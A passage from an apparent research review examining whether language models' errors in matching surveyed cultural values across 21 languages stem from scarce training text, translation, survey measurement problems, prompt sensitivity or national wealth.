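Odd wording probably hinders a model more in Shona than in Russian. A Zimbabwean who finds a question strange can ask the interviewer to repeat it and can usually guess what it means. A model that has read little Shona is less able to work out the meaning. If it gives an answer near the middle of the scale, the 50% rule will often count that as an error where people hold strong views. Such faults would raise error rates most in the languages with the least text.

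It isn't clear that translation errors produced the pattern. The published notes, which are only a selection, mention three of the eight low-resource languages and two of the thirteen high-resource ones. Swahili is among those with a faulty translation, yet the model did better in Swahili than its web share would predict. Kazemi and colleagues recorded which questions had discrepancies, so they could have repeated the analysis without them, but they don't report doing so. They kept those questions because dropping them would have removed much of the survey, and because their interpreters didn't all agree on what counted as a significant difference.

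#### Machine translation

This objection applies more strongly to studies that translate questions by machine. Durmus and colleagues used a language model to translate theirs. Kazemi and colleagues point out that the model under test may then receive a different question from the one people answered, which would inflate its measured error rate. Machine translation also tends to be worse in languages with little text, so it could produce a correlation between the amount of text and alignment even if the model reflected every culture's values equally well.

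The trolley-problem study by Jin and colleagues, the largest to use machine translation, found no gap between large and small languages. If poor translation usually created a gap, we would expect some sign of it there, although the study measured a language's size by its number of speakers rather than its amount of digital text.

### What people told the interviewers

The human survey data can also introduce errors. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, argued that the survey's main value scales aren't comparable across most countries. They tested whether answers to the questions in each scale are related in the same way everywhere, and found that this was mostly true only in rich democracies. If respect for authority and national pride belong to one outlook in Sweden but not in Ethiopia, a score that combines them doesn't mean the same thing in both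 countries.

Welzel and Inglehart, who helped develop the scales, replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that this is the wrong test. In their view, a scale should be judged by whether its country averages correlate with the things they are expected to, such as democratic institutions. A scale can meet this standard even if answers to its questions correlate only weakly with each other within some countries.

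The dispute is a serious problem for AI studies that place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which depends on such scales. It matters less for Kazemi and colleagues, who compare answers to single questions within each country. A model can predict what Ethiopians will say about abortion even if their answers don't mean the same as Greeks' answers. Comparability matters more when someone treats the error rate as a measure of how well the model reflects Ethiopian *values*.

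#### Agreement, interviews and samples

Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out. This agreement bias is more common among people with little schooling. A model could reflect a population's values accurately but still make errors because it doesn't reproduce the bias. On questions where 1 means strong agreement, the bias also lowers the average, which makes the 50% rule stricter.

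The 94 questions could be used to check for agreement bias because they include favorable and unfavorable statements about the same topics. Two of the statements are that science makes life healthier and easier and that it breaks down people's ideas of right and wrong. Two others are that immigration fills important jobs and that it increases crime. If individual respondents agree with all four statements much more often in low-resource languages, agreement bias is a likely cause of some errors. Kazemi and colleagues don't examine this.

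How people took the survey also varied by country. According to the World Values Survey, most Wave 7 interviews were face to face, but Americans answered online or by telephone, and Japanese people online or by post. People may be franker on a form than with an interviewer, which may bring their answers closer to what others write online. English and Japanese were two of the three languages in which GPT-4o did unusually well. But the third was German, and the World Values Survey doesn't list Germany among the countries that mixed methods, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

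Sampling error is probably a smaller problem. The World Values Survey aimed for an effective sample of 1,200 in larger countries, and Nigeria completed 1,237 interviews in all languages, according to the World Values Survey's *Nigeria* (2018). The Hausa averages therefore rest on only some of these. Suppose there were just 175 Hausa interviews, the minimum that Kazemi and colleagues accepted, and that answers on divorce varied as much as they did in Nigeria in 2012 (a standard deviation of 2.31). The margin of error would be:

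1.96 × 2.31 ÷ √175 = 0.34 points

When the average is 2.68, the 50% rule allows an error of up to 1.34 points. Sampling error could change the result for answers near that limit, but for few others. The true margin of sampling error is somewhat wider if interviewers visited clusters of neighbouring households.

#### The language of the interview

A more serious mismatch is between the people the model is told to represent and the people whose answers are used for scoring. Kazemi and colleagues asked the model in Hausa for a Nigerian citizen's answers, but scored these against people who took the survey in Hausa, most of whom are probably Muslims from the north. The language of the prompt is the only clue that the model shouldn't describe an average Nigerian. If it describes one accurately, its answers on religion and law may still count as errors.

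In Germany, the average citizen and the average person interviewed in German are practically the same. The average citizen and the average person interviewed in a given language differ most in countries with several large languages, which in this sample are mostly countries with low-resource languages (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, India and the Philippines). This could produce part of the link with web share. But Kenya and India are as linguistically varied as any country in the study, and the model did better than expected in Swahili and Hindi.

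Bilingual people may also answer differently depending on the interview language. Those who choose English in Lagos or Nairobi are likely to have had more schooling than those who choose Hausa or Swahili. Comparing people by interview language therefore partly compares them by education, and Wightman, Bied and De Bie found that models' answers are closer to those of educated people.

#### Candour under repressive governments

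Freedom House, which grades countries on political rights and civil liberties, doesn't rate Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia or Tajikistan as free. Kazemi and colleagues think censorship may partly explain why GPT-4o did so badly there. If people can't write honestly online, the answers of a model trained on their writing will differ from what they tell an interviewer in private.

That assumes people are honest with interviewers. Someone afraid to criticise the government online may also be afraid to criticise it to an interviewer. About a fifth of the 94 questions concern subjects on which frank answers could seem risky, such as confidence in the police, the courts and the government, or whether officials count votes fairly. If Tajiks tell interviewers that they trust the government more than they do, a model that correctly predicts their private opinion will be marked wrong.

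Low refusal rates don't show that people answered honestly, because a frightened person may give a safe answer instead of refusing. In Ethiopia, only five of 1,230 people failed to give a rating for abortion, compared with 21 of 1,200 in Greece, but the abortion question isn't about the government.

Two things suggest that lack of candour isn't the main cause. Russians, Iranians and Vietnamese also have reason to be careful, yet their languages are in the high-resource group. If fear distorted the answers, the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages should also be especially clear for confidence in institutions, but that isn't one of the three topics where Kazemi and colleagues found a gap. The evidence on elections is less clear, because their main text names political culture and regimes as the third topic, while an appendix names political participation, which covers the ten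 questions on elections.

### Answers that change with the prompt

Models often give different answers to the same question when it is reworded, or even when the wording is identical. So far, this section has treated a model's answer as fixed, and researchers as scoring it well or badly.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad measured how large these changes are. They asked twelve models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, on subjects such as abortion, God and national pride. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, several small Qwen models and AceGPT-7B. Each question came with 30 introductions, made up of ten descriptions of the respondent ("an average human being", "a typical person") in three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. The researchers also repeated one neutral version ten times to see how much the answers changed by chance.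 For each model and question, they calculated a *noise-to-signal ratio*:

ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over rewordings) ÷ spread between models

For example, Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model, gave answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable that had a standard deviation of 1.40 across repeats of the question and 1.51 across rewordings, which add up to 2.91. The average answers of the different models had a standard deviation of 2.16, so the ratio is 2.91 ÷ 2.16, or 1.35. When the ratio is above 1, a model's answers vary so much that one round of questions can't reliably tell it apart from the others.

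Of the 117 model-question pairs with usable answers, 49 had a ratio above 1. The worst ratio was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. GPT-4o, the main model in the test on 21 languages, had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did on only two.

The ratio's denominator is the spread between models, not between countries. If all the models gave similar Western answers, the ratio could be high even though every one of them was clearly different from Nigerians. Adding the two kinds of noise also gives a higher total than the usual method for independent errors, which is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. The usual method would reduce the ratio for Phi-3 Mini from 1.35 to 0.95, and the values Nguyen and Ahmad list imply that roughly ten of the 49 pairs would fall below 1. However, they couldn't fully measure random variation in the commercial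 models, so those ratios are probably too low.

Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Some answers were unstable even on questions where the ratio was low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of the 29 other versions of the prompt. Under the neutral tone, though, all ten models the researchers could place were on the self-expression side of the map. The general Western lean therefore seems much more reliable than any model's exact position.

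#### Refusals and rewording

The other two models refused to answer some questions, so the researchers couldn't place them. Llama 3.1 8B gave no rating for abortion or homosexuality under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B didn't answer the question about national pride. Refusals are most likely on the sensitive subjects that best distinguish one culture from another, so leaving refusals out of an average can bias it.

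Missing and inconsistent answers also weaken the evidence from AceGPT-7B, the Arabic model. Placing it on the map requires filling in a missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, a method Nguyen and Ahmad don't endorse. The model then lands nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. Its answers on abortion also varied across much of the scale when the question was repeated. These results are a poor basis for deciding whether Arabic training brings a model closer to Arab values.

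The Chinese evidence is better but still mixed. The two smaller Qwen2.5 models are by far the most secular of the ten models, and East Asian societies tend to be secular too. But the largest Qwen2.5 model is slightly on the traditional side, and all three are on the self-expression side.

To avoid refusals by AceGPT-7B, the study's researchers at first asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is. That wording made the question the least reliable of the ten, with a typical ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95. If a small change within English has that much effect, translating a question into another language could have a much larger one.

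#### Survey format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested changes in question format that shouldn't affect the answer. They put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In some versions, they reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The typical spread between the 15 countries in the data was 0.114, or about a third of a point on a four-point scale. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

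This matters for the test on 21 languages because WVS scales run in both directions. If a model tends to pick low numbers or the first option, its answers will be too approving on some questions and too disapproving on others. Kazemi and colleagues kept the original direction of each scale, so their error rate includes the effect of any such tendency.

In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as long-term and short-term thinking. Asking models for reasons before they gave a rating shifted their average preference between long-term and short-term thinking by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1. For attitudes to unequal power, the shift was only 0.015. Many current models reason before they answer, so results from older models that answered directly may not apply to them.

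Including a neutral option can matter even more. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced that pattern with four options, none neutral. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between the 11 countries. World Values Survey interviewers similarly don't offer "don't know" and record it only if a respondent brings it up, according to the survey's master questionnaire. A forced answer may reveal little about a model that would otherwise decline to take a side.

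#### Answering as someone from a country

The test on 21 languages depends on models being able to answer as people from a named country, which Khan and colleagues also tested. With a prompt taken from earlier work, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the answers from the 15 countries were from one another. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, the figure fell to 1.9, so the models were still a worse guide to people in one country than people in another country were.

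The first figure probably makes the models look worse than they are, because a model that picks one of four options can't match an average that falls between two of them, while one country's average can easily match another's. The fall from 6.1 to 1.9 is more informative, since it shows how much a result can depend on the prompt. Kazemi and colleagues used one prompt design throughout. Khan and colleagues don't report whether their models did worse for poorer countries, and they caution against taking their results as proof that all such evaluations are invalid.

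### When noise creates a correlation

If models' answers are this unstable, it may seem surprising that error rates follow web share at all. Noise that is the same in every language weakens a correlation, because some languages score too well by luck and others too badly. The usual correction is:

observed R² = true R² × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in error rates that would recur if someone repeated the test. If reliability were 0.7 for GPT-4o, the observed R² of 0.44 would imply a true R² of 0.63. For GPT-4-turbo, the observed R² is 0.72, so reliability must be about 0.72 or higher, allowing for sampling error, because the true R² can't exceed 1. Random noise therefore can't explain the link, and the true link may be stronger than the observed one.

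But noise that increases as text becomes scarcer can create a correlation, because an error rate counts misses in both directions. Suppose that in both German and Hausa, people average 4 on a ten-point question, and the model would also average exactly 4 over many runs. The researchers run the question three times in each language and count an error if the average of the three answers is off by 2 or more. The chance of an error then depends only on how much the model's answers vary from run to run. The figures below assume that this variation is roughly normally distributed.

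| Standard deviation of single answers | Standard deviation of the three-run average | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 8% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 25% |

If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 in German and 3 in Hausa, the model will make almost no errors in German and fail a quarter of the questions in Hausa, even if it has learned both populations' values equally well. This example is extreme, because a standard deviation of 3 is close to what picking numbers at random would produce. With 30 runs instead of three, the errors would practically disappear. More runs wouldn't reduce errors caused by a misleading prompt or translation, because those are the same in every run.

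It is uncertain whether models are more erratic in low-resource languages. Nguyen and Ahmad asked their questions only in English, and Khan and colleagues didn't compare languages. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale adjusted for self-consistency, but they studied four European languages with plenty of text.

Even if all of this is true, the text-volume view could still be partly right. If a model answers erratically in Hausa because it was trained on so little Hausa, scarce text does cause the errors, though through the model's poor command of the language rather than a lack of information about what its speakers believe. Kazemi and colleagues ran every question three times, so their data could show whether GPT-4o's answers varied more in Hausa than in German, but they report only the averages.

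## Whether low-resource and Global South languages lag in values as they do in knowledge

If training on very little Hausa leaves a model ignorant about Hausa speakers, it should make mistakes about their daily lives as well as their opinions. If models lag on facts but not on values, the amount of text would explain only competence, meaning how well a model handles a language and what it knows about its speakers. If a model knows a country well but still misjudges its people's values, that would point towards closeness to Western values, post-training or faulty scoring as the explanation.

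### Knowledge of everyday life

BLEnD (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is an older test of everyday knowledge that includes Hausa. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has questions and answers about 16 countries in 13 languages, and counts it among the tests on which models did poorly. It isn't obvious which language to ask such questions in, because models handle English best but may have learned a local fact from local text. According to *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), a 2022 test called GeoMLAMA had already shown that a country's own language isn't always the best one for asking about it.

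In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to limit how much English helps models. Native speakers used local sources to write 1,064 questions, each with one short answer, in 11 language groups. The researchers asked 21 models every question five times. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions it got right and the percentage it got right among those it attempted. GPT-5.5 got 55.1% and 56.1%, for a score of 55.6. The averages in the table below were calculated for this report from the scores they list.

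| Language | Average of 21 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 53.7 | 70.7 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| French | 52.4 | 79.7 | 58.5 | 66.5 |
| English | 51.9 | 74.9 | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| Spanish | 51.4 | 68.2 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| Russian | 45.3 | 77.1 | 55.3 | 65.3 |
| Indonesian | 41.2 | 62.9 | 37.3 | 45.4 |
| Chinese | 40.3 | 56.8 | 32.0 | 44.5 |
| Korean | 38.3 | 73.9 | 46.6 | 62.4 |
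| Thai | 36.9 | 71.0 | 45.1 | 58.5 |
| Malay | 34.5 | 70.4 | 39.3 | 51.8 |
| Japanese | 26.7 | 52.8 | 30.1 | 48.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe a "locality effect", in which models score highest on questions about the cultures that their training data probably cover best, regardless of their general fluency. They didn't measure the training data, and the ranking of languages is weak evidence for the effect. Japanese has the lowest average score, although its share of web text is nearly four times Indonesian's. The Japanese questions include more hard items about history and belief, while the Portuguese and Thai ones are easier, so scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable.

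Comparing models on the same questions avoids this problem. Doubao 2.0 Pro scored 55.7 in Chinese, above GPT-5.5's 44.5, but only 34.0 in Korean, where GPT-5.5 scored 62.4. Doubao is made by the Chinese company ByteDance, which employs some of the researchers. Among very small models, the French-oriented CroissantLLM answered 11 of the 84 French questions correctly, while a general Qwen model of the same size answered three. These results fit the idea that local training data improve local knowledge, but Doubao and GPT-5.5 differ in many other ways, and the French numbers are very small.

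A low score can also reflect caution. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but only 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai. Across all languages, it avoided a definite answer 39% of the time, more than twice as often as any other model, but when it did attempt an answer, it was right 64.5% of the time. Its low scores may therefore understate its knowledge of China and Thailand.

In a smaller check, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so the gain probably came from models understanding the questions better. But most errors remained, which suggests that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. MSQA doesn't include Hindi, Arabic or any African language, so it can't show what happens when text is really scarce.

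### Knowledge of Africa

Afolabi and colleagues tried to separate a model's command of a language from its knowledge of a country. Native speakers wrote 100 questions about Nigeria, mostly on population and health statistics, in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and translated them into English. The researchers then asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

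| Subject of the question | Asked in English | In Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

They conclude that missing knowledge matters far more than language. In English, accuracy is about 30 points lower for Nigeria than for the other two countries, while asking about Nigeria in Yoruba instead of English lowers accuracy by only 9 points. But accuracy on Nigeria is only 20% in English, so it has little room to fall. On questions about Britain, switching from English to Yoruba lowers accuracy by 22 points.

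Proportional drops in accuracy are fairer to compare than drops in points. Asking in Yoruba instead of English lowers accuracy by about 44%, whether the question is about Nigeria or the UK. Asking about Nigeria instead of the UK lowers it by 57% to 61%, depending on the language. The country therefore matters more than the language, but the gap is much smaller than it is in points.

The amount of text in a language isn't all that affects how well models handle it. Pidgin has the fewest Wikipedia articles of the five languages, about 1,600, but it reduces models' accuracy the least, probably because it is close to English. Letting the models answer in English made almost no difference, so difficulty expressing answers in Hausa or Yoruba wasn't the main problem.

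The test covers a narrow kind of fact, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. When Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 about all 54 African countries in English, it correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics. They suggest that statistics are hard because they appear in tables in PDF reports, whereas models train mostly on prose. They also argue that old training data aren't to blame, since the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census than on figures from 2024, but this evidence is weak because only three questions concern the census.

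The contrast between culture and statistics matters for research on values because a country's average answer to a WVS question is a statistic. A model could correctly answer many questions about Nigerian weddings and politics but poorly estimate how many Nigerians think divorce is never justifiable.

Knowing about a culture also differs from mentioning it. Stepanyan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o open questions, such as which dishes to recommend to a chef, and counted references to 29 countries. The United States came up far more often than any other country, while Indonesia, Ghana and Morocco hardly appeared. The models may have had information about many Ghanaian dishes that they didn't mention by default.

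Language affects results more on other African benchmarks. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) has about 7,500 question-answer pairs on everyday culture in 15 African languages. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered almost no open-ended questions about pictures correctly when asked in the local language. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the subject matter. They reason that models already know a good deal about everyday culture, so poor language skills can hide more of that knowledge.

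Stronger models lose less accuracy in low-resource languages. In one of the fact-checking tests in *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 88% of English claims correctly and an average of 83% across ten African languages, from 77% in Wolof to 87% in Amharic. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* also lists Wolof among the weakest languages. Even the older Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Models therefore tend to be more competent in languages with more resources, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the task and the model.

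### Values and opinions

If values followed the same pattern as statistics, models should be least accurate about African countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* recently tested this in 40 countries. It asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in each country would answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, and measured how far each model placed a country from its latest position in the WVS. The average error was 0.15 to 0.24 units, depending on the model, compared with an average distance of 0.40 between a country and the centre of the map.

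Iran had the smallest error, at 0.09, and Thailand the largest, at 0.40. The other four of the five worst were Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and a country outside East and Southeast Asia. So Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines weren't in the bottom five, and at most one of Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Peru was. The researchers conclude that the errors don't follow a simple divide between high-resource and low-resource languages. The extremes also don't fit the view that models do better on richer countries, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are much richer than Iran. Iran's result doesn't fit the idea that models do best on countries with Western values either.

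This is good evidence that current models can place poorer countries fairly accurately on the map. However, the ten questions are well known, and the models may have memorised published results. The positions also describe whole countries, so Nigeria's position is weak evidence of Hausa speakers' values.

The four badly placed Asian societies are all among the 16 countries whose values, according to the study, clearly moved in one direction or reversed. The models' answers tended to fit surveys from about four to seven years before the latest one. Outdated text could therefore explain some of these errors, regardless of how much text there is.

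Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, put 35 WVS questions to models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. With standard prompts, such as one that names the country, the models did fairly well on the United Kingdom and significantly worse on countries that the researchers describe as underrepresented in training data. However, the researchers chose the study's other nine countries, which include Ghana, Jordan and Sweden, because those countries' values lie at the edges of the map. A model that gives moderate answers would do badly on such countries even if it had been trained on plenty of text about them.

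Abels and colleagues then gave the models profiles of real respondents' values, taken from their answers to other survey questions. Errors fell most for countries such as Ghana. The questions were in English, so weak language skills can't explain why the models had done badly on Ghana. The models either lacked information about Ghanaians' values or didn't use what they had.

#### African and Latin American surveys

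Afrobarometer (2026) interviews 1,200 to 2,400 adults in each of 38 African countries, in the language each respondent chooses. Its data would suit a test of whether models match people interviewed in Hausa less well than people interviewed in English. The largest comparison so far, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), didn't run this test. It tested 45 older models on 20 datasets and used English throughout. It names Afrobarometer and a survey of Americans as examples of the kind of data that models predict best.

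This seems to count against any African gap in opinions, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. For each question, the models had to predict the combined answers of everyone in the dataset, which hides differences between countries. The scoring also compares a model's error with the error of spreading answers evenly over the options:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error ÷ average error of an even spread)

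Suppose a model's prediction is off by 10 percentage points. Its score is 75 if an even spread would be off by 40 points on average, but 50 if an even spread would be off by 20. A survey on which most people agree can therefore produce a higher score even if the model's errors are the same size.

Hu and colleagues also include Latinobarómetro, a survey of Latin America. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compares 189,696 simulated respondents with a representative survey of Chileans. Accuracy was above 90% on questions about trust but varied widely between questions. These differences relate to topic, since the country and language stay the same. Chile is also one of the richer countries in Latin America, so it is a poor guide to how models would do in Peru or Bolivia.

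#### Religion in Asia

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, including India, Japan, Indonesia and Vietnam. The researchers scored how closely the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers matched the public's answers, with 100% a perfect match. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. The researchers conclude that models represent opinion well on broad social issues but struggle with religion.

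Their finer breakdown only partly supports this. GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8%) than on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on a mixed group of other questions (89.5%). The high scores for non-religious questions are identical to those for questions about government and politics alone, so the clearest contrast is between politics and everything else.

The audit can't show whether the gap varies with a language's resources. Its detailed results for Sri Lanka, Taiwan and South Korea each come from a different open-weight model, so any difference between the three countries could be due to the model.

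It does show differences that a language's web share can't explain. In a separate test about India, GPT-4o-mini tended to rate negative descriptions of Shia and Sunni Muslims as more plausible than positive ones, and did the reverse for Hindus and Sikhs. The test measures stereotypes about groups rather than agreement with their values, but all the groups live in the same country.

Hu and colleagues also found that models' scores fell by 9.9 points when they were asked to predict the answers of people with a particular level of religious practice, compared with 1.2 points for gender. The researchers had selected questions on which groups differ, so these losses are probably larger than usual. A weakness in predicting religious people's answers could be mistaken for a weakness in low-resource languages. If religion shapes more of people's answers in Nigeria than in Germany, a model that predicts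 religious people's answers poorly will make more errors about Nigerians, even if it was trained on a lot of Hausa text.

### Three situations within the Global South

The rival views predict different results for some countries in the Global South. Hausa and Shona have very little text. Nigeria uses English and Peru uses Spanish, two of the languages with the most text, but both countries are poorer than the United States and Spain. Indonesian and Vietnamese have a moderate amount of text, and most of their speakers live in middle-income countries. The table shows each view's predictions about errors on values.

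| Situation | More text | National wealth | Closeness to Western values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, Shona | Large errors | Large errors | Large errors where values are far from Western ones |
| Nigeria in English, Peru in Spanish | Small errors | Errors similar to those in countries with similar incomes | Larger errors for Nigeria than for Peru |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese | Larger errors than for Japanese | Larger errors than for Japanese | Errors that depend on the country's values, not its language |

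The post-training explanation predicts much the same results as the explanation based on closeness to Western values. If scoring causes the gap, the gap should shrink on a measure that doesn't penalise errors more when people choose low numbers. Distance on the cultural map is such a measure, and African countries don't stand out on it.

The evidence on values in languages with little text still comes mainly from Kazemi and colleagues, who found high error rates in Hausa, Shona and Amharic. The newer studies mostly examine whole countries or use English. Asking factual questions in Hausa or Yoruba clearly lowers the average model's accuracy, so scarce text probably does reduce competence. The high error rates on values are consistent with either text volume or wealth as the explanation.

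Nigeria is poorer than the UK but also uses English, and models were right about its statistics 20% of the time, compared with 49% for the UK. This gap counts against the simple version of the text-volume view, in which only the amount of text in the language matters. It fits a version based on the amount of text *about* a population, and it also fits the wealth view.

The evidence on values is less consistent. Abels and colleagues found larger errors for countries like Ghana than for the UK, but the cultural map study suggests that Nigeria and Peru can't both be among the worst cases. Kazemi and colleagues' results excluding English, Spanish and Portuguese don't show whether Spanish text from other countries helped the model with Peru.

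**Languages with a moderate amount of text.** Japan is richer than Indonesia and Vietnam, and Japanese has more text, so Japan should have smaller errors if either text volume or wealth predicts accuracy. On the cultural map, however, Japan was among the five countries with the largest errors, and Indonesia and Vietnam were not. Sukiennik and colleagues ranked Japan ahead of both, but their score depends on how unusual a country's values are. MSQA doesn't settle how the countries compare on knowledge either, because its Japanese questions were harder than its Indonesian ones.

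### How far the newest models have caught up

The gap in knowledge between languages has narrowed, at least in the strongest models. On MSQA, OpenAI's score in English rose by 7.8 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, while its average in the other ten languages rose by 10.4. The gap between its best and worst languages fell from 28 points to 22. Japanese gained 18 points and Korean 16, but Indonesian gained only 8 and stayed more than 13 points behind English.

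The improvement seems to extend to some African languages. In tests by Afolabi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answered questions about the UK and US almost as accurately in Nigerian languages as in English, whereas the accuracy of Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 fell by about two thirds. GPT-5.6 answered 28% of the questions about Nigeria correctly in English, 29% in Hausa and 31% in Igbo, but only 22% in Yoruba. No model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. The best models are therefore almost as accurate in Hausa as in English, but they are still far less accurate on Nigerian statistics than on British or American ones.

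We don't know how much the gap in values has narrowed, and general progress in language models may not be enough to close it. Abels and colleagues found that larger models weren't clearly better at predicting a country's answers when given only its name.

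## Whether asking in the local language brings out local values

The text-volume view assumes that a model asked a question in Hausa draws on what it learned from Hausa text, including the opinions in it. If so, the model should match Hausa speakers' views better when asked in Hausa than in English, and this benefit should be larger for languages with more text. But if a model gives much the same answers in every language, or if naming Nigeria in an English prompt works just as well, the amount of Hausa text matters less.

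### Separating language from country

A researcher can ask a question in English or in the local language, and can name the country or leave it out, which makes four kinds of prompt.

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | "Is divorce justifiable?" | "Answer as a Nigerian. Is divorce justifiable?" |
| Hausa | The same question in Hausa | The same instruction and question in Hausa |

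Comparing the two prompts that don't mention a country shows the effect of changing only the language, but any benefit may have little to do with Hausa training text. A question in Hausa probably comes from a Nigerian, so the model could draw on what it learned about Nigerians from English text. Comparing the two prompts that mention Nigeria removes most of this advantage, because the country is given in both. If the Hausa prompt still produces better answers, Hausa training text probably helps.

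Kazemi and colleagues always used the local language and the country's name together, so their results can't isolate the effect of the language. Rystrøm and colleagues used the language alone.

Even comparing all four prompts can't fully isolate the role of text. Models transfer some knowledge between languages, so a model might learn about divorce in Kano from Hausa text and use it when answering in English. The English and Hausa prompts would then do equally well, even though the Hausa text had mattered. A poor command of Hausa could also hide the benefit by making the Hausa answers worse.

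### Changing only the language

In an early test in 2023, Durmus and colleagues gave an Anthropic model survey questions and found that translating them into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of the languages' speakers. In English, with no country named, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming another country could bring the answers closer to that country's, though the model sometimes gave stereotyped reasons.

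*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* reports a similar result for much newer models. In English with no country named, the models' answers were about 0.31 to 0.37 away from the survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers measured how much closer each model came in 13 language-country groups when they changed the prompt. One version changed only the language. Three others, also in the local language, named the country by having the user say where they were from, asking the model to answer as someone from that country, or asking it to predict how such a person would answer.

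| Model | Language only | User names own country | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Positive numbers mean the answers moved closer to people's. Changing the language changed the answers about half as much as asking for a prediction did. But for three of the four models, the new language moved the answers slightly further from the speakers' on average. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction closed about a fifth of the gap between its answers and the speakers', while changing only the language closed none of it.

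The language-only averages are probably a little too close to zero, because three of the 13 groups speak English and for them this prompt is the same as the starting point. Gemini's results are less complete than the others, since it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions. The researchers never named Egypt or Russia in English, so the study can't show whether the local language helps once the model has the country's name.

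Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, tested more languages but only one model, the older GPT-4o-mini. They asked it whether acts such as cheating on taxes, abortion and political violence are justifiable. They put the questions in the languages that the WVS or its European counterpart had used for interviews in each country, without naming any country. The answers varied considerably by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

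The differences between GPT-4o-mini's answers in different languages often didn't match the differences between those languages' speakers. The model condemned tax cheating and bribery in nearly every language, although people's views on these vary more. On political violence, its answers varied more from country to country than people's do. Overall, its answers for Western and non-Western countries were closer together than the survey answers are. Translation errors could explain some of the variation between languages. The method also can't distinguish countries that share a language, because the model receives the same Spanish question for Chile as for Argentina.

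### Naming the country

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) made a much larger comparison in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, published in *Computational Linguistics*. They put 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's Values Survey Module to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, in 11 languages. Native speakers checked the translations. With repeats, this produced 332,640 answers.

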